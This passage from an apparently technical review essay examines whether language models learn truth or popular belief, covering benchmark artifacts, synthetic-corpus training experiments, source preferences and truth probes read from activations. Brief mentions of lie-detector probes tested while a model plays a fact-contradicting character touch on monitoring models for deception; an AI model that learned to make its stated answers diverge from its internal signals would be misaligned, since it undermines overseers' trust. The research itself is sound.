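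The clues still seem able to mislead classifiers. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write new pairs in which the false answer contained the negations and hedges and the true one was a bare assertion, and they kept 131 after checking. Their probe, a classifier that reads a small Llama model's activations, chose the true answer in only 27% of these pairs after training on the full TruthfulQA. Training it on the cleaned version raised this to 45%, which is still worse than guessing. The same problem could affect any truth probe trained on the full benchmark.

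However, a true answer sometimes has to deny something. If a superstition predicts bad luck, the true answer is that nothing happens. The cleaning kept only 6 of the 22 pairs about superstitions and 6 of the 21 about myths and fairy tales, so it removed many of the popular beliefs that made the test interesting. A more basic problem is that TruthfulQA mostly asks about things people get wrong, so a model that had learned to favour whichever answer denies something would do well without being able to tell popular falsehoods from popular truths. This problem is worse in the psychology test, where a program that always printed "false" would get a perfect score because that is the expected answer to all 50 statements.

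### How firmly models hold their corrections

Choosing a true answer is also easier than writing one. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) gave three models 128 false statements about each targeted fact. Llama then wrote the planted falsehood in answer to 17 questions about cities, but for 10 of them it scored the true answer higher in a direct comparison. None of the models ever wrote the true answer while scoring the falsehood higher, so a two-choice test can make a model look more truthful than its writing is.

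Even when a model calls a claim false, slightly rewording the claim can change the verdict. In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-v2 to judge 211 false claims about the climate from a fact-checking dataset. They kept only the claims that each model correctly called false, which left between 110 and 181 per model. They then rewrote each claim in six forms that express uncertainty, such as a question, a conditional, or a statement with "may" or "It is believed", and asked again. Each model judged every statement five times, and the majority verdict counted.

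About 25% of the rewritten statements no longer received the verdict "false". Most of the six forms had similar effects, but phrases about belief changed around half of the verdicts (80 of 181 for GPT-4o-mini and 55 of 110 for DeepSeek-v2).

Many of those changes may be reasonable. For example, van de Sande and colleagues point out that "Some people believe the earth is flat" is true, and they do not assume that "false" is the right verdict on an uncertain statement. They also counted every response other than "false" as a change, even when the model only repeated the question. The 25% therefore measures how often the wording changed the outcome for claims that the model had already rejected, not the model's error rate.

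Each model also estimated, on a scale from 1 to 100, how often people make statements of that type. The higher the estimate, the less likely the model was to call the statement false. An estimate ten points higher was associated with roughly double the odds of a verdict other than "false" for GPT-4o-mini, about 60% higher odds for DeepSeek-v2, and about 30% higher odds for Llama 3. The relationship was statistically significant in all three models but explained little of the variation in DeepSeek-v2 and Llama 3.

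The experiment can't show that the models treat popularity as evidence of truth. The models estimated the frequencies themselves, and nobody checked those estimates against a corpus. The rewording alone could also have produced the correlation, because a vague statement about what people believe is both harder to call false and easier to imagine someone making.

Koopman and Zuccon also found that models generally accepted more myths when the prompt began "I truly believe" and fewer when it began "I'm very sceptical of". The researchers then had a model write a passage explaining why each statement was a myth and put that passage in the prompt. Acceptance fell to zero in every model except GPT-4o, where it fell to 8%. When the passage argued for the myth instead, acceptance rose to 65% for Llama 3.3 and 51% for Gemini, but was only 4% for Llama 4.

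Koopman and Zuccon take the first result as proof that the models already had the knowledge to refute the myths, but the request had identified the statement as a myth. They tested no true statements, so the models might have argued against those just as readily. It is safer to conclude that the models had learned how to argue both sides.

### What a test of refutable errors would need

All these tests use claims that people had already found to be false. Lin and colleagues cite a source, such as a Wikipedia page, for every TruthfulQA answer. Koopman and Zuccon took their 50 myths from a 2009 book that debunks each one, and the climate claims come from a dataset that labels them false.

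The myths may not be the majority view in the training data. People who want to debunk the idea that we use 10% of our brains have more reason to write about it than people who believe it. Koopman and Zuccon say the models they tested might have seen more text refuting the myths than supporting them, but they could not check because most companies do not disclose their training data. If so, a model could get these questions right just by repeating the majority view.

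A few TruthfulQA questions may come closer to testing refutable errors. For example, GPT-3 wrongly answered that you can't marry your first cousin in California. A corpus that included the state's marriage law could refute that answer even if nobody had ever written about the mistake. But the benchmark doesn't label these questions, so its overall score can't show how well models answer them.

To test refutable errors properly, researchers would need a searchable corpus. They would have to confirm that many texts make the false claim, that other material shows it to be false, and that no text draws that conclusion. The last is the hardest to confirm, because a correction can appear in any wording or language. They would also need a source outside the corpus to establish the truth.

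The test would also need true claims that are as popular as the false ones. For example, if it includes an inn whose forty guidebooks are contradicted by a land survey, it should include another inn with forty guidebooks and a survey that supports them by showing a building. A model that rejected 70% of the false dates and 65% of the true ones would have barely distinguished between them. Researchers could also train a second model on the same corpus without the surveys. If it rejected the false dates just as often, the first model had not been using the surveys.

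The questions would also have to stay private. Once researchers published them with their answers, later models could train on the corrections.

Koopman and Zuccon propose further pretraining OLMo 2, a fully open model, on texts that support or refute particular myths, so that researchers would know what it was trained on. As they describe it, though, the experiment would measure the relative influence of a myth and its corrections on the model. To test whether a model can detect an error from evidence, researchers would have to supply the evidence without the corrections.

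## What does training do when the corpus contradicts itself?

When a corpus gives several answers to the same question, training usually leads a model to give each of them some probability. If the wrong answers differ from one another, each gets only a little, so the right answer can be the most probable even if most writers got it wrong. This is less likely when many writers give the same wrong answer, because that answer gets the probability that would otherwise be split among several. Researchers study this by writing the contradictory texts themselves, so that they know exactly how often each answer appears.

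Suppose a hundred people write down the year a bridge opened. Forty give the right year, and the other sixty split evenly among twelve wrong ones. A model that learns these frequencies gives the right year a probability of 0.4 and each wrong year 0.05. It will be right 40% of the time if it samples from these probabilities, and every time if it always picks the most probable answer. But if all sixty copied the same wrong year from a handbook, the most probable answer would be wrong.

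A setting called temperature moves a model between these two ways of answering. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of the right year rises from 0.4 to 0.16/(0.16 + 12 × 0.0025), or about 0.84. If the sixty people all gave the same wrong year, the same setting would lower it from 0.4 to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or about 0.31.

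### Models that outperform their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this effect on chess. They trained small models to continue game records from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data.

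The chess models beat the best players they were trained on only at low temperatures. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if every player contributes equally to every position, a model at temperature 1 can't beat the best player, because its expected score is the average of the players' scores. Lowering the temperature makes the model's choice of move something like a majority vote among the players. In the model trained on the weakest players, this raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice from 23% to 30%. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions, probably ones where weak players blunder in different ways.

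The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not play like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. The stronger players' moves were indeed less varied, although the researchers could measure this only in common positions. If the players all misjudge a position in the same way, a vote among them repeats the mistake.

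In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested facts instead of chess. They invented facts about fictional people and places and simulated writers who each knew only some of them. When a writer didn't know a fact, the program usually replaced it with a random alternative of the same kind, such as another country. After training on text from a hundred writers who each knew just 20% of the facts, a model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On a typical question, about twenty writers would give the right answer, while the other eighty writers' answers would be spread across the alternatives.

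Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconception. They describe another way for a model to outperform the writers it learns from, which requires that people tend to write more about what they know. For two writers, a and b, the model can beat both only if the average of (rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b) over the test questions is positive, where r is how well a writer answers a question and g is the writer's share of the text about it. If ten dietitians each write nine articles on the iron in spinach and eighty other people write one each, the dietitians' figure appears in 90 articles, while a mistaken figure shared by all the others appears in 80.

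In a simulation of this, models reached nearly perfect accuracy with enough writers, even when each writer knew only a small part of the facts. But the program seems to have drawn each writer's mistakes separately, so it didn't really test a misconception that most writers share. The dietitians' claim also prevails only because they outnumber everyone else in the text, whereas in the real history of spinach, one footnote contradicted more than two hundred newspapers.

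Another of their experiments comes closer to the case of a refutable error, because no single simulated writer knew all the facts the model had to combine. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and more than 60% when it first wrote out the connecting fact. But the simulated writers made no mistakes, so the training data contained no widely repeated wrong answer.

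### How to measure a preference for the right answer

A model that learns the most common answer can be right even if training has no tendency to favour truth. To test for that tendency, researchers have to make right and wrong answers equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, did this by training models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one.

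The problems covered arithmetic, factoring, equations and calculus, and had step-by-step solutions. One problem was to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In one corpus, the incorrect solutions contained random slips, such as 2x + 11. In another, they consistently followed a false rule for each type of problem, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5. Krestnikov calls these coherent errors, and they are a small-scale version of a shared systematic error.

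The main measure is the share of probability that the model gives to the correct solution:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false))

The sum includes every incorrect solution that the error-generating program could have written for that problem. Because half the solutions in the corpus are correct, a model that only reproduces frequencies has a share of exactly 50%.

Researchers have more often compared the correct answer with just one incorrect answer, which can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and splits the rest equally among ten incorrect ones, because it has no basis for favoring any one of them. The incorrect solutions together are as likely as the correct one, so the model has no preference for the truth. But each incorrect solution has a probability of only 0.05, so the model would appear to be 100%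 accurate when the correct solution is compared with them one at a time.

### Random slips and a false rule

The table shows averages over four training runs at each model size. The pairs column gives the percentage of problems on which the correct solution beat the one incorrect solution in the corpus.

| Parameters | Random slips: share | Random slips: pairs won | False rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
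| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

In the 86-million-parameter model, the correct solution had a 59.0% share against random errors, nine points above its frequency. In the pairwise test, the advantage was 37 points. On a second corpus, where each problem appeared with either a correct or an incorrect solution but not both, the share was 59.4%.

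Small models assign some probability to incorrect solutions that never appeared in training, so their low shares don't mean that they favoured mistakes. Even when Krestnikov trained models on a similar corpus without any errors, the correct solution's share was only 64.1% at 3.5 million parameters, compared with 99.7% at 86 million. This makes it hard to tell whether the smaller models had a slight preference for the truth. On the second corpus, such a preference appeared in models with 12 million parameters or more.

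When the false solutions followed a false rule, the models showed no preference for the truth at any size. They gave the true solution a higher probability slightly less than 50% of the time because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to be more probable. When the solutions were equally long, the model with 86 million parameters gave the true one a higher probability 49.3% of the time.

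This result makes sense if one imagines reading the corpus without knowing any algebra. Half the solutions multiply both terms in the brackets, and half multiply only the first. The two rules are equally regular, and nothing in the corpus indicates which one mathematicians use, so the training objective rewards a model for learning both.

The difference also affected what the models wrote. In the 86-million-parameter models' most probable solutions to 500 problems, those trained on random slips were right 52.8% of the time, and those trained on a false rule 35.5%. Random slips remained fairly harmless even when they outnumbered correct solutions four to one. The correct solution then had a share of 36.1%, although it made up 20% of the corpus.

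Krestnikov found the same lack of preference in ordinary prose. The test used 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and a fixed list of replacements that changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs gave the original a higher probability in 46% to 49% of pairs.

### Errors a model can predict

A false rule makes errors consistent, but it also makes them predictable, since anyone who knows the rule can work out the wrong answer from the problem. To examine predictability more closely, Krestnikov trained models on multiplication errors chosen in different ways and scored them against the same list of possible wrong answers, about 17 per problem. In one corpus, the wrong answers were chosen at random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined how far off the answer was, so the answer might be 4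 too high whenever that digit was 7.

These models had 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. At the largest size, the correct answer's share was 56.6% against random errors, 49.3% against a single false rule and 43.7% when the last digit determined the error. Results were similar at the smaller sizes. When the error depended on two or three digits, which made it harder to predict, the share was just under 50%.

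At 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer still had a 64% share when compared with only the wrong answer that the corpus would have used. Its overall share fell below 50% because the model also gave probability to the other wrong answers on the list. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the models had come to prefer a predictable falsehood to the truth. As Krestnikov points out, they may instead have been less sure of their arithmetic.

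### What happens when the false rule is more common

If a false rule appears more often than the correct one, the model usually follows the false rule. Krestnikov's smallest models gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions used the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Each problem has only one false solution, so these figures can't be distorted by probability being split among several. They measure how often the false solution was more probable, not how much probability it received.

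*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that frequency also matters in a full-sized model, the open model OLMo. The more often a fact appeared in the pretraining corpus, the more likely OLMo was to recall it correctly. This relationship emerged early in training and grew stronger. The study measured recall of true facts, so it doesn't show how often a model gives a common falsehood instead of a rarer truth, but repetition presumably helps models learn falsehoods too.

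### Withdrawn claims and an exception

The title of Krestnikov's paper refers to an explanation that the current version no longer claims to have shown. A model can predict text more efficiently if it finds a short description of the patterns in it. The rules of algebra provide such a description, but thousands of unrelated errors have none. The first version argued that models favor the truth for this reason, and that they should favor it more strongly when the competing system of errors is more complicated.

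Its main evidence came from corpora with several false rules, where the program chose a rule at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the correct solution's success rate in paired comparisons from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The success rate rose because the models divided the false solutions' probability between the two rules. A second experiment used a single false rule that required between 1 and 64 stored numbers. If complexity made the false rule less probable, the correct solution's share should have risen as the rule required more numbers. At 86 million parameters, it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

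Krestnikov also withdrew the claim that models of every size favour truth, and the claim that models favour false rules when those rules are worded more simply. The length of the solutions explains the second result.

The 55.6% in the second experiment is an exception to the main finding. In that version, the first multiplication in every problem was wrong by the same amount. Although this false rule was very simple, the correct solution still had the advantage at all four sizes. Nobody has explained this, but the later steps of each solution followed ordinary arithmetic, so perhaps the rule wasn't consistent enough with the text around it.

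Two smaller experiments are relevant to whether a model might detect such inconsistencies. In one, sums were one too high and differences two too low, so 5 + 3 gave 9, but 9 − 3 gave 4. Comparing the two rules would have exposed the problem, but models with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct solution a higher probability in only 49% of pairs. In the other, Krestnikov added checks from other kinds of problems to the tasks with false rules. The correct solution then had the higher probability in 71% of pairs at 3.5 million parameters and 61% at 86 million. This is encouraging for refutable errors, but Krestnikov did not measure the share, so it is unclear how much of the gain is real.

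These results come from small models and artificial texts. The 86-million-parameter models never completed a multi-step arithmetic problem correctly, so they could not check those answers by calculating. A model that can do the arithmetic might reject a false rule that these models could not. The share is also hard to measure in ordinary prose, where a sentence can be wrong in thousands of ways. When Krestnikov tried to measure it on Wikipedia paragraphs with a single name, there were about 2,800 possible replacements, and even a model trained only on the originals gave the right name just 5.6% of the probability.

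### Do truthful writers form a group?

Nothing in these mathematical corpora identifies who wrote a solution. Real texts contain clues about their writers, and a writer who is right about vaccines may also be right about spinach. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models use such clues. They hypothesize that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and that a model learns to represent these writers as a group, or "persona". The model could then continue a text as a member of that group would.

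The researchers tested the idea with invented arithmetic. Each operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they chose one at random to count as true. Every equation began with a symbol identifying its writer. In one corpus, two writers nearly always used the true meanings of all four operators, while a third nearly always used the false ones. Four other writers each used only three of the operators, so the model had to predict how they would use the fourth.

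The model's predictions fit the hypothesis. It predicted the true meaning of the fourth operator for writers who had used the true meanings of the other three, and a false meaning for writers who had used three false ones. Joshi and colleagues then trained models on a corpus where the first three writers were each right about only two operators, with little overlap. Truthful writers no longer formed a group, and the model tended to predict a false answer even for the most truthful of the other four writers. That writer most resembled one who was wrong about the fourth operator.

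With the first corpus, a simple classifier could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whoever the writer was. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both answers and then outputs the one the writer would give.

The experiment shows that a model can learn which writers agree with one another. It can't show that the model recognises truth, because the researchers chose the true meanings at random. If they had swapped the labels "true" and "false", the model would have learned the same groups. Joshi and colleagues say they don't know whether the features behind a truthful persona are meaningful or superficial. They also expect the mechanism to fail on subjects where the corpus contains no true statements. The mechanism could therefore help a model detect errors that some writers correct, but it would help little with a mistake that the careful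 writers share.

The evidence from a real model is mixed. Researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open chatbot, by training it further on a small set of true answers, which covered most of the questions in TruthfulQA. On the remaining questions, which were about unrelated facts, the percentage of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to people. Training on false answers had the opposite effect.

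Alpaca might have learned to be generally truthful, or it might have learned that the right answer in TruthfulQA often contains a "no", a pattern that Namjoo and colleagues later measured. Because of this risk, Joshi and colleagues also tested it on 83 questions based on another collection of misconceptions. Training on true answers raised truthfulness on these questions only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. Some of the training's effect therefore carried over to the new questions, but it mostly made answers less truthful.

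In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) later tested more directly whether models separate what is true from what sounds true. They gave partly trained versions of OLMo 3 a prompt with obvious statements, labelled true or false, about things like the location of the Eiffel Tower. They then tested the models on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that had learned only what sounds true would do badly on both.

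During pretraining, accuracy rose and fell sharply from one saved version of the model to another, even though scores on ordinary tests were stable. Wen and colleagues think that shallow and more general ways of answering compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which one prevails. The result of a single test on a finished model could therefore depend partly on when its developers stopped training.

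### Which sources and styles win

If a model learns which writers tend to be right, this should affect how it learns from them later. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found this effect in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on questions and answers about them. The training texts also included statements about who each alias was, with one meaningless tag on every statement that fitted the answers and another on every statement that didn't.

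The researchers then trained the model on new statements about new aliases, with no questions to check them against. The model drew more on the statements with the reliable tag when it later answered questions about those people. The difference was small but statistically significant, and larger in bigger models. As in Dawid and Skene's method, though, a source that shared everyone's mistakes would look reliable.

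Style can serve as a similar clue. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote biographies of 1,000 invented people, giving each person two conflicting sets of facts. For example, a newspaper-style text might give one birthplace and a novel-style text another. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on equal numbers of texts from each set, then checked which facts the model assigned a higher probability.

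When a newspaper and a novel gave conflicting facts, the models favored the newspaper's version 63.9% of the time. The rate depended on the type of fact, from 55% for employers to 80% for birth dates. The models favored newspapers over social media posts 60.7% of the time and correctly spelled texts over badly spelled ones 59.5% of the time. They favored newspapers and scientific reports about equally. Newspapers kept their advantage when the test statements were written in the style of a novel, so the wording of the test did not cause it. In another family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

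Li and colleagues suspected that models prefer formal texts because those texts usually agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to invented newspapers and added neutral texts that mostly supported one group of newspapers. The model came to favour that group's claims even about people for whom it had seen no supporting texts. The preference for newspaper style disappeared when the added texts supported newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels.

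These experiments used fine-tuning, so they don't prove that the original preference formed the same way during pretraining. They do suggest that a well-written text has an advantage only as long as other texts tend to support texts like it.

More recent tests have mostly put the conflicting claims in the prompt, so they show how a trained model weighs sources, not what it learns from them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models contradictory information about fictional people and organisations, attributed to invented sources. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72% of the original preference between sources.

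Models don't apply these preferences reliably, either. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), which presents competing answers from more and less trustworthy sources, no model consistently chose the more trustworthy source. Changing only the order of the sources affected some models' answers. When Encyclopaedia Britannica contradicted Reddit, Llama 3.3 was roughly 9 to 24 percentage points more accurate if Britannica came first.

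### Why the spinach story would win

Besides truth, four properties of an answer affect whether a model learns it: how often the corpus repeats it, how consistently its supporters state it, how easily the model can predict it from the question, and how much the texts that state it resemble others that are usually right. No experiment has compared all four on one scale, but frequency looks the strongest. A 60% majority was enough to make models prefer a false rule in most cases, and repetition overturned their preferences for formal styles and official sources.

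The claim that spinach is unusually rich in iron had all of these advantages by 1910, while Bunge's footnote had only its scholarly style. A model trained on a corpus from that year would probably have learned that spinach is unusually rich in iron, even if it had also learned the footnote.

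## Do a model's internal signals of truth follow the facts or the majority?

Truth probes, which read a model's activations, can sort true statements from false ones on many topics. But researchers have mostly built and tested them on facts that most texts get right, so the probes may be detecting the majority view instead of truth.

### How to build a truth probe

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, use the standard method. They start with short statements that people have labelled true or false, on six topics including the locations of cities, the symbols of chemical elements and the classes of animals. They run each one through a model and record the activations at the statement's last token, because by then the model has processed all of it.

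A model computes new activations at every layer. The researchers use those from the layer where the true and false groups are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, that is layer 12.

They then fit a classifier. Logistic regression adjusts the probe's weights to make the labels as probable as possible. A simpler method, the mass-mean probe, subtracts the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones and uses the difference as the weights. Suppose there were only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The weights would be (2, 0), so the second activation would have no effect, and the probe would classify a statement as true if the first was above 2, the midpoint between 1 and 3. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but the calculation is the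 same.

The last step is to test the probe on statements it wasn't fitted to, preferably on a different topic. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A probe has thousands of weights, so it might find a pattern in almost anything. To test for this, Bao and colleagues replaced the trained parameters of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and fitted four kinds of probe to statements about animals. The AUCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.58. With the trained parameters, all four reached 1.0, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned, though the test can't show what.

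### Four kinds of claim

A claim can be true or false, and it can be popular or unpopular. In a corpus that stops in 1910, the combinations might look like this:

| | Popular | Unpopular |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Paris is the capital of France. | Spinach has about as much iron as other green vegetables. |
| **False** | Spinach has far more iron than other green vegetables. | Rome is the capital of France. |

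A probe that detects only popularity would classify both claims about France correctly and both claims about spinach incorrectly. Nearly all the statements in a typical probing dataset are like the ones about France. If 990 out of 1,000 are popular truths or unpopular falsehoods, this probe will be right 99% of the time.

A test restricted to popular falsehoods and unpopular truths would show whether a probe follows the facts or the majority. A probe that followed the majority would rank every popular falsehood above every unpopular truth and get an AUC of 0, while one that followed the facts would get 1.

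What a probe learns from ordinary data depends on which signal is stronger. Suppose that being true adds a list of numbers t to a statement's activations, and being popular adds another list, p. A mass-mean probe fitted to popular truths and unpopular falsehoods then has the weights t + p. The score of an unpopular truth minus the score of a popular falsehood is

(t + p)·(t − p) = |t|² − |p|²

where |t| and |p| are the lengths of the two lists. If the popularity signal is twice as long as the truth signal, the popular falsehood gets the higher score. Yet the activations still contain a truth signal, which a probe with different weights could read. A probe that fails on popular falsehoods therefore doesn't prove that the model has no record of the truth. Methods that fit a probe without any labels have to separate the same two signals with even less help.

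Some studies have good reasons to leave out the cases that would help answer this question. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines whether probes can recover a model's normal answer while it plays a character who contradicts the facts. It discards every question the model normally gets wrong, because a mistake isn't a lie. This also removes any question on which the model accepts a popular falsehood.

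Covering more subjects doesn't fill the gap either. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) covers five kinds of truth, including logic, ethics and definitions. One of its true statements about fiction is that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. What is true in a novel's world is whatever the text asserts, so no probe could separate the two there.

### Why a model would learn to track truth

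Pretraining rewards only prediction, so a model is unlikely to develop a truth signal unless the signal helps it predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that it does help, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that says the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the rest of the text.

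The experiment testing this idea used texts of only four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Every subject has one correct attribute. For each text, a program draws a hidden truth bit, which is true with probability ρ. If the bit is true, both attributes are correct; otherwise the program picks both at random from a list.

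The model never sees the bit, but it can infer it from the first pair. To see what that is worth, suppose the model has memorised every correct attribute and the list contains a large number of attributes, N. If the model ignores the bit, its best strategy is to give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ and each of the others (1 − ρ)/N. Its penalty is then −ln ρ on true texts, and −ln(1 − ρ) + ln N on false ones. If it uses the bit, the penalty drops to zero on true texts and to ln N on false ones. The average saving is

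H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This quantity is the binary entropy of ρ. It is largest, about 0.69, when half the texts are true, and falls to about 0.056 when 99% are true. Even then, a model still gains by tracking the bit.

The main experiment used 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the texts were true. A model with a single layer learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches of 128 texts, it memorised the correct attributes and predicted them with near certainty, even when the first pair in the text was false. A linear classifier could not yet tell true texts from false ones. That became possible quite abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million texts. At roughly the same time, the model began to give the correct second attribute a lower probability when the first was wrong. This distinction between true and false texts took longer to appear when 99.9%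 of the texts were true, and it never appeared when all of them were.

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how the signal can arise. In a simplified version of the model, "France" adds a pattern to the activations and "Paris" adds the opposite pattern, so the two largely cancel, while "France" and "Rome" leave a remainder. The model then rescales its activations to a fixed overall size. After a true pair, the activations contain little besides the prediction of the next attribute, so the rescaling magnifies that prediction and makes the model more confident. After a false pair, the remainder makes up much of the activations, so the prediction is magnified less. In the fully trained model too, a linear probe could separate true from false only after the rescaling.

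Large models show some of the same behaviour as the toy model. Llama 3 8B was given statements about which language someone speaks, and the probability it gave the right answer was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues then subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations. This tended to raise the probability of the right answer, even after false sentences. The model therefore seems to use the signal, although the researchers don't expect its mechanism to be identical to the toy model's.

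They also checked whether false events cluster in real text, using 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event. About 2.09% of the events with a definite label were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was roughly twice that, at 0.09%. The share of false events also had 23% more variance from article to article than chance would produce.

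The news figures are weaker support than they look. Such labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place contains an event labeled "false". The clustering may show only that some articles report that an event didn't happen.

A more serious limit for studying shared errors is that Ravfogel and colleagues define the true attribute as the one that appears most often with a subject in training. If 99% of the texts had paired France with Rome, the model would have memorised Rome, and its truth signal would have marked Paris as false. The wrong attributes were also random, so no single one could appear nearly as often as the correct attribute. A shared error could appear more often than the correct attribute and be treated as true.

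Co-occurrence could still help a model detect a widely repeated error. If texts that praise the iron in spinach also made many claims that the rest of the corpus contradicts, the model could learn to doubt the iron claim because it appears alongside them. This is close to the truthful personas that Joshi and colleagues proposed, and it fails in the same case, when otherwise careful writers repeat the error.

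### Beliefs that used to be popular

Old scientific beliefs seem useful for separating truth from popularity, since many people once held them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses them to test whether a model's internal signal of truth changes when it plays a historical character. The study covers ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Renaissance adviser. For each, a language model wrote 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed, such as, for Darwin, that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. It also wrote 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

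The researchers fitted their probes to 1,600 ordinary true and false statements and applied them mainly to Llama 3.3 70B. They then used several methods to make the model take on each character. With only a prompt, it answered questions about its identity in character every time. Fine-tuning it on 300 in-character answers worked almost as well.

The probe's scores moved much less than the answers. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, fine-tuning raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more intensive method, which trains the model on a written account of the character's worldview and on its own self-descriptions, raised them by 0.124. Role-play generally lowered the probe's scores, but less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for matched falsehoods. With a prompt alone, this difference appeared for all 15 characters.

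The model's behaviour mostly matched the probe's results. The researchers presented one of the character's false beliefs as the model's own statement, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After the simple fine-tuning, the model stood by such beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for statements that were true in the character's day and still are. After the more intensive method, it stood by 62% of the false beliefs.

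Sturgeon and colleagues then tested whether the model represents "people of that era believed this" and "this is true" in the same way. A separate linear probe distinguished the era's false beliefs from the matched falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy. The cosine between its direction and the truth direction was −0.003, meaning the two were nearly perpendicular. The truth probe did not score false statements higher for having once been widely believed. It gave the era's false beliefs an average of −1.10 and the matched falsehoods −0.97, compared with +0.41 for statements that were accepted then and are true now.

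That rules out the explanation that truth probes respond to any claim some group has sincerely held. It doesn't show whether they follow the facts or the majority, because majority opinion has changed. Writers today mostly mention the aether to explain that physicists gave it up. Both sets of falsehoods are therefore unpopular in a modern corpus, and a probe that responded only to today's consensus would also have given them low scores.

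The right angle is also less informative than it sounds. Every statement used to find the era-belief direction is false today, so tracking truth could not have helped the probe. The instructions for writing the statements also differed. One set called for superseded theories and outdated medical beliefs, and the other for fabricated historical events and errors already debunked at the time. That difference may account for some of the 95.2%. A fairer test would use a vintage language model whose corpus stops in Darwin's lifetime, because the aether would be a popular falsehood in that corpus.

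### How well the signal holds up

A probe that detects truth should work on new topics, new wording and negated sentences. Negation is a useful test because sentences like "Paris is not in Japan" are true but hardly anyone writes them, so a probe that only detected familiar strings of words would do badly on them.

Bao and colleagues fitted probes to positive statements on each of their six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, the weakest model, but worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in the version of Llama-3.1-70B trained to follow instructions. The researchers infer that a consistent truth direction develops only in more capable models. They counted any AUC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar, but the result is still good evidence against the crudest account, in which probes detect common phrases. It doesn't count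 against the possibility that probes detect the majority view, since anyone who accepts that Paris is in France will also accept that it isn't in Japan.

The probes were also somewhat useful in practice. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 55% of trivia questions correctly. A probe fitted only to simple statements accepted 80% of the model's answers, and 64% of the accepted answers were right. That means only about 20% of the rejected answers were right.

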